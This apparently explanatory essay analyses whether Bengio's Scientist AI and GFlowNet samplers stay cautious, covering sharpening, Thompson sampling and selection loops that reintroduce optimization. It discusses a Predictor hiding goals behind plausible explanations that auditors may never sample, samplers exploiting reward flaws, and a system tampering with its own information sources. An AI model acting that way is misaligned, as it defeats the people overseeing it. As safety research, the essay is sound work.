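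Contextualization is part of the answer, because users can ask whether the compound is dangerous instead of what an inspector would write. The other part is the Explainer, which has to express its explanations in ordinary language. The Predictor's probabilities for those statements feed into the final answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent and so raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the Predictor relied on a hidden agent to explain the data, and could put this into words, the idea should appear among the sampled explanations, where people could find it.

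Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem. A network may represent things that no sentence captures, and their definition of a cautious Predictor allows for such hidden knowledge. The worst case would be a goal-seeking process inside the network that produced coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this would take many coordinated errors, which nothing in training would favour.

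The reply makes safety depend more on sampling than the rest of the argument does. People can inspect only the explanations the Explainer produces, and direct answers come without explanations. If the Explainer rarely produces a certain kind of explanation, an auditor may never see it, even if the Predictor would assign it a high probability.

### Evidence so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments on these requirements, but Bengio and colleagues suggest several. Researchers could compare a Predictor's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody would make it. They could also check that its probabilities stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, and examine samples from the Explainer to see whether its explanations actually rely on facts. Until someone runs these tests, the case for contextualization rests mainly on informal arguments.

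Some hopes for the design are broader than the formal argument. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the organization 80,000 Hours, writes that Bengio believes he has found a way to ensure that AI is honest and never goes rogue. LawZero describes the 2026 result more narrowly, as an argument that depends on assumptions and addresses only the risk that a Predictor develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor, though LawZero is working on agentic extensions.

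The argument also only partly applies to LawZero's short-term plan, which is to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. The Predictor in the 2026 paper does not start from such a model. The guardrail would begin with whatever goals and habits the language model had already picked up from human writing and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning experiments could still show whether their training objective makes a model safer and more accurate. Those experiments would not establish that a system trained this way from the start would have no goals.

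## Does the sampler stay soft? Temperature and accumulating data

The three views first disagree about whether a sampler that starts by drawing options in proportion to their reward will keep doing so. Designers can sharpen its distribution to get better results, and a posterior also sharpens on its own as data accumulates.

### The reward exponent

The *reward exponent*, β, is the power to which a designer raises every reward before sampling. It is the inverse of the temperature, so exponents above 1 sharpen the sampling distribution. At β = 0, the rewards have no effect.

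In the one-in-a-million example, the sampler's chance of picking the special option rises from 0.1% at β = 1 to 50% at β = 2 and 99.9% at β = 3. The change is abrupt because the chance stays small until the special option's reward, raised to the power β, is comparable to the number of its rivals.

If the special option had a reward of 2 instead of 1,000, exponents of roughly 10, 20 and 30 would produce the same three percentages, so the exponent alone is a poor measure of a sampler's caution.

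### Exponents in molecule design and optimization

GFlowNet researchers have sharpened their samplers since the first experiments, in which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained one molecule generator on the plain reward and another on the reward raised to the fourth power. An exponent of 4 makes a molecule that scores 8 sixteen times as likely as one that scores 4, instead of twice as likely. The second network's molecules scored higher, as the team had predicted.

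With a fixed exponent, the designer must decide before training how selective the sampler will be. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), which looks for fast ways to order the steps of a computation, instead gives the network the temperature as an input, so users can adjust the selectivity each time they run the sampler.

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, applied the same idea to four design tasks, two with small molecules and two with short genetic sequences. They trained their network with exponents between 10 and 50, then checked its loss at 5,000. It remained stable, whereas an ordinary GFlowNet trained directly at 5,000 was extremely unstable. On three of the tasks, their network also produced samples at high exponents with higher rewards than those in its training data. The design largely removed instability as a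 practical limit on how sharp a GFlowNet could be.

In combinatorial optimization, the user wants the best solution among an enormous number of combinations, so the sampler is meant to be sharp. In *Let the Flows Tell*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained GFlowNets that efficiently find high-quality solutions to such problems on graphs. *Ant Colony Sampling with GFlowNets for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) combines a GFlowNet, which proposes promising regions, with a search method modelled on ant trails, and reports strong results on seven benchmark tasks.

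### What the Scientist AI would sharpen

The 2025 Scientist AI paper itself considers using this technique. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write that changing the temperature, along with other methods, can "turn GFlowNets into approximate combinatorial optimization machines". When a question arrives, the network would search for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. The same search could help against attackers whose prompts exploit gaps in a guardrail's training. The guardrail could generate explanations and artificial cases that fill the gap before it answers.

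Neither use involves choosing plans, but a hard search for explanations is still risky. Suppose the laboratory's system puts the risk of fire at 21% and has two possible explanations. One is that the compound contains a flame retardant, which would lower the risk to 2%. The other is that a large batch traps heat, which would raise it to 90%. If the score is the reduction in uncertainty, the first explanation scores 0.60 bits and the second 0.27, because 2% is closer to certainty than 90%. A proportional sampler would produce the reassuring explanation 69% of the time. With an exponent of 4, that would rise to 96%.

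The design can correct for this by checking how probable each explanation is, but only if the sampler still produces the alarming explanation often enough for the system to check it.

### Language models trained to match rewards

Reward matching has had its largest trials in language models. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning that maximizes a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A matching method aims instead for a distribution in which

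probability of an answer ∝ original model's probability × exp(β × reward)

This is the Bayesian formula with the original model as the prior. The multiplier β works like the exponent, because exp(β × reward) is exp(reward) raised to the power β.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiplier of 15 and compares such a method with PPO and with GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and uses a multiplier of 8. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which Yoshua Bengio co-authored, divides the reward by a coefficient that shrinks during training. The coefficient's final values are equivalent to multipliers of 250 for school mathematics and 20 for writing summaries.

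| Study | Task | Final multiplier | Reward matching | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Six mathematics benchmarks, 32 billion parameters | 15 | 48.4% | PPO 43.3%, GRPO 38.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 40.9% | PPO 32.0%, GRPO 32.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | School mathematics problems | 250 | 54.6% | Only VinePPO comparable, taking nearly 50 times as long |
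| Bartoldson and colleagues | Summaries, win rate judged by a larger model | 20 | 86% | PPO 86% |

Matching did not score higher in every comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, FlowRL scored 54.5% on one set of competition problems, while GRPO scored 64.5%. At 235 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' method scored only slightly higher than GRPO, 83.4% to 82.4%, though it had trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) reports another GFlowNet-based method, whose first-try accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition was up to 29.1% better than GRPO's and up to 40.0% better than FlowRL's.

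Overall, matching performed at least as well as maximizing, so it did not limit what these models could do. It also worked when the reward was for causing harm. Liu and colleagues used matching to train a model to write prompts that make other models produce harmful text, which is called red-teaming. Its prompts succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier attacker.

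### How soft the targets are

These methods are less soft than the word "matching" suggests. With a multiplier of 250, training aims to raise the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸. Bartoldson and colleagues found that sharper final settings tended to improve accuracy, and they stopped sharpening only because training became unstable at a multiplier of roughly 330.

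The multipliers of 8 and 15 are effectively much larger, because both methods divide the logarithm of an answer's probability by the answer's length to stop long answers from destabilizing training. Liu and colleagues show that if all answers have the same length, the effective multiplier is β times that length. For answers of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a multiplier of 8 becomes 8,000. The loss in FlowRL contains the same division, so its 15 becomes 15,000. A network that met either target exactly would almost never give a wrong answer to a question that the original model could sometimes get right.

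Such a network could still give different correct answers. If all correct answers earn the same reward, no multiplier on the reward changes their probabilities relative to each other, so they stay as varied as they were in the original model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly notes that a model can lose entropy by becoming more accurate without its correct responses becoming less diverse. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate the variety of solutions from 1 to 5. PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and their own method 3.93.

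Graded rewards offer no such protection. With the multiplier of 20 that Bartoldson and colleagues used for summaries, an extra half point of reward multiplies a summary's probability relative to a rival's by about 22,000. If that half point comes from a flaw in the reward model, a sampler that matches its target distribution will exploit the flaw nearly as reliably as a maximizer.

Variety is also not good evidence that a model samples in the intended proportions. FlowRL trains a separate network to estimate the normalizing constant. When Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. They also gave both versions an artificial target with three peaks, and both produced nearly uniform samples that missed the peaks. FlowRL does improve results on mathematics, but probably not because it matches the target distribution accurately.

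Related research sharpens a model's own probabilities without a reward. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses MCMC to sample from a language model's distribution raised to a power above 1, and reports reasoning performance comparable to reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that drawing several answers and keeping the best largely reproduces the samplers' gains. Training a model to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully gave erratic improvements, limited to certain models and tasks.

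How much keeping a model soft lowers its success rate depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) varied the penalty for moving away from the original model and compared the results with those of a method that rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training. At the largest penalty, a small model produced at least one correct answer in eight tries on 82.5% of the problems in one task, compared with 79.7% with rehearsal, and its solutions were more varied. On a second task, the same penalty reduced the success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% with rehearsal.

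A developer facing the second kind of task has a strong reason to reduce the penalty, but *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that nothing preserves diversity once the penalty reaches zero.

This pressure is strongest for systems that people judge by their best answers. A developer who wants accurate probabilities from a sampler of theories has no reason to move the exponent away from 1. But the posterior can become just as sharp while the exponent stays at 1.

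### More data acts like a lower temperature

A theory's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observations, if these are independent. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so with n observations,

posterior ∝ prior × exp(n × average log-likelihood)

The number of observations now has the effect that β had. If the average log-likelihoods stay the same, ten times as much data has the same effect as raising every likelihood to the tenth power.

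Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 50%, 60% or 70%, and these three theories start out equally probable. The table gives the posterior when exactly 60% of the flips are heads.

| Number of flips | 50% heads | 60% heads | 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 100 | 11% | 81% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | over 99.9999% | 0.00000002% |

After 10 flips, a sampler of theories draws all three regularly. After 1,000, it would need hundreds of millions of draws to come across either of the less likely theories. It still samples in exact proportion to the posterior, but in practice it does the same thing as best-theory choice.

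Accumulating data lowers the temperature only between theories that fit the data differently. The laboratory's never-ignites and large-batch theories have equal average log-likelihoods on small samples, so the difference between them is still zero when multiplied by any n. However many small tests the staff ran, the sampler would keep drawing the large-batch theory, which is what a guardrail needs. More data therefore does not remove the caution about untested dangers, as long as the theories that predict those dangers fit the existing records as well as the alternatives do.

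A sharp posterior is also harder to learn, as Deleu and colleagues found when they gave their causal-graph sampler more data. The difficulty resembles the instability Kim and colleagues saw at high exponents. A network trained on a very large dataset may miss the narrow peak that contains most of the probability.

### When narrowing is learning and when it is not

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Someone who has seen 1,000 flips should be more confident than someone who has seen 10, and a guardrail that still gave the 50% theory a 31% chance after 1,000 flips would be ignoring evidence. But choosing an exponent of 10 treats 10 flips as if they were 100, which raises the probability of the 60% theory from 38% to 81% with no new evidence.

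The reply is right if and only if the true theory is on the list and the system counts the evidence correctly.

Suppose the coin comes up heads 60% of the time, but the only theories are 50% and 70%. On average, each flip slightly favours the 50% theory, by about 0.0024 on the logarithmic scale. With heads on exactly 60% of the flips, that theory has a probability of 51% after 10 flips and 92% after 1,000. After 10,000, the odds in its favour are more than 40 billion to one, although it is false. More data makes the system more certain but no more accurate. Statisticians call a set of theories *misspecified* when it leaves out the true one.

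The theory that the data favour may be worse at predicting danger. Suppose one theory of a chemical plant predicts ordinary readings slightly better than another, gaining 0.001 on the logarithmic scale with each one, but gives an explosion a chance of one in a million. The other theory puts that chance at one in a hundred, which is about right. After 100,000 ordinary readings, the first theory is ahead by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Each explosion would favour the second theory by a factor of only 10,000, so it would take eleven to put that theory ahead. A third theory with the strengths of both would soon overtake them if the sampler found it.

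Miscounting the evidence is a more ordinary mistake. If someone flips the coin 10 times, gets six heads, and a hundred documents repeat the result, a system that treats the documents as independent will count 1,000 flips. It will then give the 60% theory a probability close to 1, when the right probability is 38%. Copying every record a hundred times raises the likelihood to the hundredth power. An engineer who knew about the copying could undo its effect by raising the likelihood to the power of one hundredth. An exponent of 1 is therefore correct only if the system correctly counts how much independent evidence it has.

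This matters for a system that learns from human writing, where much of the text repeats other text. The 2026 design records who made each claim, which is a partial safeguard because a theory can then explain a hundred matching reports as copies of one. But the Predictor has to infer who copied whom, and where it fails, its posterior will be too sharp even if it samples from that posterior perfectly.

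## What Thompson sampling shows about strong optimization

The second disagreement is about whether a system that samples its hypotheses must achieve less than one that simply optimizes. *Thompson sampling*, an algorithm that W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments, shows that it need not. It draws a random hypothesis before each decision, yet its average performance approaches that of the best possible policy. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, write that researchers largely ignored the algorithm until experiments published in 2010 and 2011 showed it outperforming the best existing methods. Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn then used it.

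### One round with two treatments

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A has helped six of its first ten patients, and treatment B has helped four of ten. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes the standard algorithm for yes-or-no results like these. The algorithm keeps a *Beta distribution* for each treatment, a curve showing how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. The curve has two parameters that both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second. Treatment A's posterior is therefore Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 58%, and treatment B's is Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 42%.

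When the next patient arrives, the algorithm draws one success rate at random from each posterior. Suppose it draws 52% for A and 57% for B. It acts as if these were the true rates, so it gives the patient treatment B. If the treatment fails, B's posterior becomes Beta(5, 8).

Treatment B has about a 20% chance of winning the draw. After the failure, its chance in the next round falls to 15%, whereas a success would have raised it to 26%. With 100 patients per treatment and the same success rates as before the failure, B's chance would be only 0.24%.

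The table compares this with two other rules.

| Rule | Chance of choosing B after 10 patients each | After 100 patients each |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher estimate | 0% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 20% | 0.24% |
| Proportional sampling by estimated success rate | 42% | 40% |

Researchers also call Thompson sampling "probability matching", which is easy to confuse with a GFlowNet's reward matching. Thompson sampling chooses each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, whereas reward matching chooses each treatment in proportion to how good it is. Reward matching would keep giving 40% of patients the worse treatment no matter how much evidence accumulated.

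### How little performance it loses

*Regret* is the total reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. If the true success rates are 60% for treatment A and 40% for treatment B, each use of B yields 0.2 fewer successes on average than A. The proportional sampler would lose about 80,000 successes over a million patients.

Agrawal and Goyal proved that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, the expected regret after T rounds is at most a constant multiple of

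log T ÷ Δ + 1 ÷ Δ³

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It does not assume the prior is right, because the algorithm uses the Beta curves only to keep track of the evidence.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, sharpened this result for yes-or-no rewards. They proved that in the long run the algorithm uses a worse option about log T ÷ K times, where K is the KL divergence between that option's results and the best option's. This matches a lower bound that Lai and Robbins had proved for every algorithm that performs reasonably well on all such problems. For the clinic, K is 0.4 × log (0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log (0.6/0.4), or 0.081. Leaving out lower-order terms, the algorithm would give treatment B to about 85 of the first 1,000 patients and 170 of the first million, resulting in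 about 34 fewer successes over the million.

Agrawal and Goyal's bound becomes very large when the gap Δ is tiny. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a bound that does not depend on Δ. With N options and T rounds, the regret is at most a constant multiple of √(N × T × log T), so the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Russo and Van Roy's analysis helps to explain why the losses stay small. They define the *information ratio* of a round as the square of its expected regret divided by the information it is expected to give about which option is best. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, then

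expected regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

where H is the entropy of the initial beliefs about which option is best. A round can have a high expected regret only if it is also expected to be very informative, and there are only H units of information to gain. With two options, Γ is at most 1. If each treatment is equally likely to be the better one, H is 0.693, and the bound for 1,000 patients is about 26 lost successes. If the clinic is already 99% sure which treatment is better, the bound falls to about 7.5. The proof needs a finite set of options and rewards that vary by at most 1. The bound is an average over the prior, so it doesn't guarantee good results in a situation the prior considered very unlikely.

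### From single choices to long plans

In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) studied a version of Thompson sampling for agents that plan many steps ahead. At the start of each episode, such as one attempt at a game, the agent draws a complete model of its environment from the posterior. It works out the policy that would be best if that model were true and follows it until the episode ends.

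The proof starts from the fact that, given the records so far, the true environment and the sampled model have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The expected regret therefore equals the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in reality. This difference shrinks as the agent visits the places where its models are wrong.

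*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) improved the bound, though its proof covers only certain priors. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proved that the unmodified algorithm's regret grows at the best possible rate under any prior, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double the total regret and halve the average regret per episode.

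These results also describe average performance over the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the algorithm may learn slowly in some difficult environments. Goo and Hong assume exact sampling and exact planning, which a real system could only approximate. Approximation errors would make an agent less effective, but they are a poor safeguard because more computing power reduces them.

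*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) contains the most general result. The agent may be unable to see everything that matters, and it may never return to an earlier situation. The only assumption is that the true environment is on a countable list of possibilities and has a prior probability above zero. The agent draws an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for it over a long planning horizon, and then draws again. The expected gap between its performance and the best possible performance goes to zero. The agent may still make bad mistakes occasionally, but their probability also goes to zero.

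The posterior gradually concentrates on environments that make the same predictions as the true one about everything the agent experiences. A policy that is best for one of these environments is then very likely to be nearly the best in the true one, so the agent never has to identify which environment is true.

### Where the optimization happens

Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, then chooses the best action under that hypothesis. The random draw makes the agent try different actions while it is uncertain. As the posterior narrows, the same action is best under most of the hypotheses drawn, and the agent behaves like an ordinary maximizer.

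If the reward has a flaw, the agent will learn to exploit it. In the one-in-a-million example, a Thompson sampler that had learned the rewards would choose the option with a reward of 1,000 every time, while the proportional sampler almost never would. A designer can make Thompson sampling milder by changing its goal. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) studies satisficing Thompson sampling, which is designed to learn an action that is good enough instead of the best one.

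Sampling can even make an agent less cautious than averaging over its hypotheses would. Suppose the laboratory gains 1 unit by heating the large batch safely and loses 20 if the batch catches fire. With a 21% risk of fire, heating has an expected value of about −3.5, so an agent that averages over the theories doesn't heat the batch. A Thompson sampler draws one theory each round and ignores the others, so it heats the batch whenever it draws the never-ignites theory, which happens 76% of the time.

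Leike and colleagues give an example in which this behaviour loses reward but is not dangerous. One lever always gives a reward of 0.99. Among 100 other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. An agent that averages over the 100 possibilities, and puts enough weight on the near future, keeps pulling the reliable lever and loses about 1 unit of reward over 100 pulls. A Thompson sampler keeps drawing theories in which some untested lever gives 1, so it tries about 50 levers before it finds the right one and loses about 50 units.

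If one of those levers did permanent damage, the agent might pull it before learning what it did. The proof that average regret goes to zero therefore also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Convergence to the best performance does not require this assumption, but it does not mean that the agent avoids traps. Every action in an inescapable trap is equally bad, so an agent caught in one counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an agent that converges in this way "has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure".

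Thompson sampling is strong evidence against the idea that sampling hypotheses is itself a form of mild optimization. A Thompson sampler keeps many theories in its posterior but consults only one at a time. Keeping many theories could still make a system cautious, as in the first view of the Scientist AI, but only if the system consults them together before anyone acts.

### Sampling a theory without choosing an action

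The Scientist AI also draws theories from a posterior, but it only reports a probability, such as the 21% risk of fire. It does not compute which action would be best if the sampled theory were true. More computing power brings a Thompson sampler closer to the highest achievable reward, and the Scientist AI closer to the correct posterior probability.

The results on Thompson sampling therefore show that the Scientist AI differs from a strong optimizer because it lacks the action step. This supports the third view, that safety comes from the absence of goals. A programmer could turn the laboratory's forecaster into a Thompson sampler by adding a reward and a few lines of code that draw a theory from the same posterior and carry out the best action under it.

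The code around the Predictor may therefore matter as much as the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agentic scaffold that proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch, and a non-agentic Predictor that forecasts the consequences. Any optimization over patches happens in the scaffold, even if the Predictor's forecasts are honest.

Thompson sampling can also help train a sampler of theories without giving the sampler any influence over the world. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) uses this method to decide which construction routes a network should train on, and reports good results on a grid and a task with long sequences. If the network builds theories, a bad choice of route wastes computing time or leaves a theory undiscovered.

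### The experiment generator

One part of the 2025 design does propose actions in the world. Bengio and colleagues would train a GFlowNet to suggest experiments, favouring those expected to yield a lot of information, a quantity they call *information gain*. Calculating this for every candidate would take too much computation, so they would first train another network to estimate it from simulated examples.

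For each example, the system draws a candidate experiment, a theory from the posterior, and a result that the theory predicts. The estimator learns from a score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under the drawn theory to its average probability over all theories. Suppose the experiment is to heat a large batch. If the system draws the large-batch theory, the simulated batch catches fire, and the score is log₂ (1 ÷ 0.214), or 2.2 bits. If it draws the never-ignites theory, nothing burns, and the score is 0.35 bits. Over many draws, the score averages 0.70 bits, which is the experiment's information gain.

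The whole cycle looks a lot like Thompson sampling. The system draws theories, proposes an action, receives the result and updates its posterior. The main difference is that a Thompson sampler chooses its action by maximizing, while the generator chooses by sampling. But the difference may be small in practice, because the paper says only that the probability of an experiment "increases with" its information gain. If a designer raised the scores to the fourth power to save laboratory time, the large batch's share of proposals would rise from six in seven to more than 99.9%.

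The generator also pursues information instead of reward. Leike and colleagues draw the same contrast between Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an agent that periodically maximizes expected information gain. Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be best under some theory, so it may never learn about the rest of its environment. BayesExp explores more completely, which is useful for a scientist but also hazardous. A Thompson sampler that drew the large-batch theory would leave the batch alone to avoid the loss, but the generator gives the batch a high score because the theories make different predictions about whether it will burn.

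Unlike reward, the information to be gained has a limit. The posterior over the laboratory's three theories has an entropy of 0.96 bits, so no series of experiments can be expected to yield more than that. If the staff heat one large batch safely, the expected information from heating a second falls from 0.70 bits to 0.08. The generator therefore gains less and less by proposing the same dangerous test. The limit would matter little for a system that considers every theory a language can express, because it could find informative experiments almost indefinitely.

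Bengio and colleagues leave it to humans to perform or simulate the experiments, after a guardrail has checked them for danger. This differs substantially from the agent that Osband and colleagues studied, which also plans inside a model but affects the world by carrying out the plan itself. A person who reviews a proposed experiment can refuse it or take precautions, such as heating the batch behind a blast wall. However, the person sees only the experiments that the generator proposes, and a laboratory that ran every proposal automatically would let the generator act on the world directly, as that agent does.

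The paper also warns that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. It suggests excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it makes its predictions. This may be hard to enforce if people cannot understand every step of a complicated procedure.

Human review helps most when the sampler has missed the large-batch theory, because the generator and the guardrail then both lack it. The generator would rate the large batch and another small test as equally informative and propose the large batch half the time. The guardrail would estimate the risk at 3%, below a 10% limit, and allow the experiment unless a chemist objected.

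## When repeated sampling and selection add up to an optimizer

The third disagreement is about what people and programs do with the samples. A *selection loop* draws many samples, scores them, keeps the best and may then repeat. A laboratory would be using such a loop if it drew 1,000 proposals from the experiment generator and ran only the most informative one. The generator would still be sampling as designed, but the laboratory would be choosing experiments almost as a maximizer does.

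### The best of n draws

Keeping the best of n draws multiplies an option's probability by at most n, whatever the score. An option with probability p in a single draw comes up at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the loop can choose it only if it comes up. This probability is never more than n × p, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1/n of options has the same limit.

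For the special option in the one-in-a-million example, p is about 0.1%.

| Draws | Ceiling (n × p) | Chance of choosing the special option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 5,000 | None | 99.3% |

This is plain proportional sampling with one draw and nearly maximization with 5,000. Increasing the number of draws strengthens the optimization, much as raising the reward exponent does. About 700 draws give the special option a 50% chance, the same as an exponent of 2, and about 7,000 give it a 99.9% chance, the same as an exponent of 3. But someone who inspected the sampler would see an unsharpened distribution, because the selection happens outside it.

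*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds how far selecting among n draws moves the whole distribution. The KL divergence from the original sampler is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller than this formula, which researchers often treat as exact. In the example, the true divergence is about 3.7 for 1,000 draws and never exceeds 6.9, while the formula grows without limit. A small divergence also offers little reassurance, because a designer who used the formula to cap it at 6 would allow about 1,100 draws, enough to choose the special option two times in three.

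The limit on how much selection can raise an outcome's probability grows quickly when each round builds on the previous round's best draw. If each of k rounds multiplies the probability of the next step by up to n, the loop multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by up to nᵏ. Suppose a program needs six improvements, and each has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a draw once the earlier ones are in place. Without selection, all six appear together once in a million attempts. Keeping the better of two draws in each round raises this to 47 in a million, against a limit of 64 (2⁶) in a million. With 50 draws a round, or 300 in total, the loop succeeds 97% of the time, while 300 attempts at the whole program would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

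This works only if the scorer gives a higher score to each partial improvement. If it rewarded only the finished program, the loop would have no basis for choosing which draws to build on. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same fact in their 2026 safety argument. They argue that reliably reaching an outcome that is very unlikely by chance takes "optimization guided by a signal of proximity", and they withhold such a signal from the Predictor's training. A selection loop around the trained Predictor can reintroduce such a signal.

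### Systems that search by generating and selecting

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, applied this method to mathematical discovery. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes how a language model altered short pieces of code and a single numerical score guided the search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a more general system. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes. An evaluator, which the user usually writes, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database, though the ranking also preserves some variety in features such as length.

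On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution about 75% of the time and set a new record about 20% of the time. It also found the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. *The Little Scientist* reports that a later system of this kind, ShinkaEvolve, produced state-of-the-art solutions to several tasks with as few as 150 samples.

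The language model learns nothing during this process. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the method to a problem about grids of zeros and ones, notes that AlphaEvolve uses only existing models and never trains them on the target problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes the direction of the search to the database and the evaluator's feedback. Without them, the same model produces programs of varying quality with no direction toward better ones.

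This is good evidence that a loop can supply the search, but it isn't a clean test of a generator without goals. AlphaEvolve prompts its model for better programs, and the model has learned something from human code about what makes a program better. Natural selection, which AlphaEvolve's loop imitates, is a cleaner case because mutations aren't directed toward any goal.

A loop can also produce another optimizer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), some of the evolving programs are themselves search methods. The evaluator gives each one a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best mathematical object it finds. The language model uses a lot of compute to design a search, which can then run at scale with little compute and without the model.

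*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) treats random sampling and evolution as two ends of one scale. A budget of 200 generations can go to one long evolutionary run, several shorter runs, or a fresh start for every generation, which is random sampling. On the paper's most numerically delicate task, the settings with one long run and with ten short runs did best, but all the evolutionary settings performed similarly. A designer may therefore have considerable freedom to shorten a loop without losing much performance.

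*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reports results that are among the strongest published since AlphaEvolve. Teams of AI agents improved algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in the proof checker Lean. These results show what generating and checking can now achieve, but they are weaker evidence about goalless generators, because the proposers are agents.

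Selection methods are also changing. *AgentDiscover* (2026) notes that in AlphaEvolve-style systems, the model only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed. Some newer systems have a coding agent run the search. One of them, Meta-Harness, has no selection rule. Instead, an agent reads every earlier attempt with its score and decides what to change next.

### Turning the Scientist AI into an agent

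The Scientist AI could perform both steps of a selection loop, since it can generate candidate answers and estimate how likely each is to succeed. Bengio and colleagues concede that repeated querying could turn it into an agent, and this could even happen by accident. If each new question included the latest observations, the combined system could also become aware of its situation.

Bayes' rule shows how sampling high-probability plans could come to mimic reward maximization, as they warn it might. Suppose a company wants to sell a fireproof compound and asks what a supplier that won contracts probably did. Each supplier picks one of three plans and uses it for every contract it seeks.

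| Plan | Suppliers using it | Chance of winning a contract | Share of plans, given one win in one attempt | Share of plans, given five wins in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the standard test results | 90% | 10% | 71% | 0.1% |
| Run extra tests | 9% | 30% | 21% | 4% |
| Falsify the results | 1% | 90% | 7% | 96% |

Asking about one win makes fraud seven times as common among the sampled plans as it is among suppliers. If the question is about five wins, nearly every sampled plan involves fraud, because the chance of winning is raised to the fifth power. This has the same effect as a reward exponent of 5, even though the sampler's temperature hasn't changed. The system answers honestly and has no preference for fraud, but it correctly infers that a supplier with five wins probably cheated.

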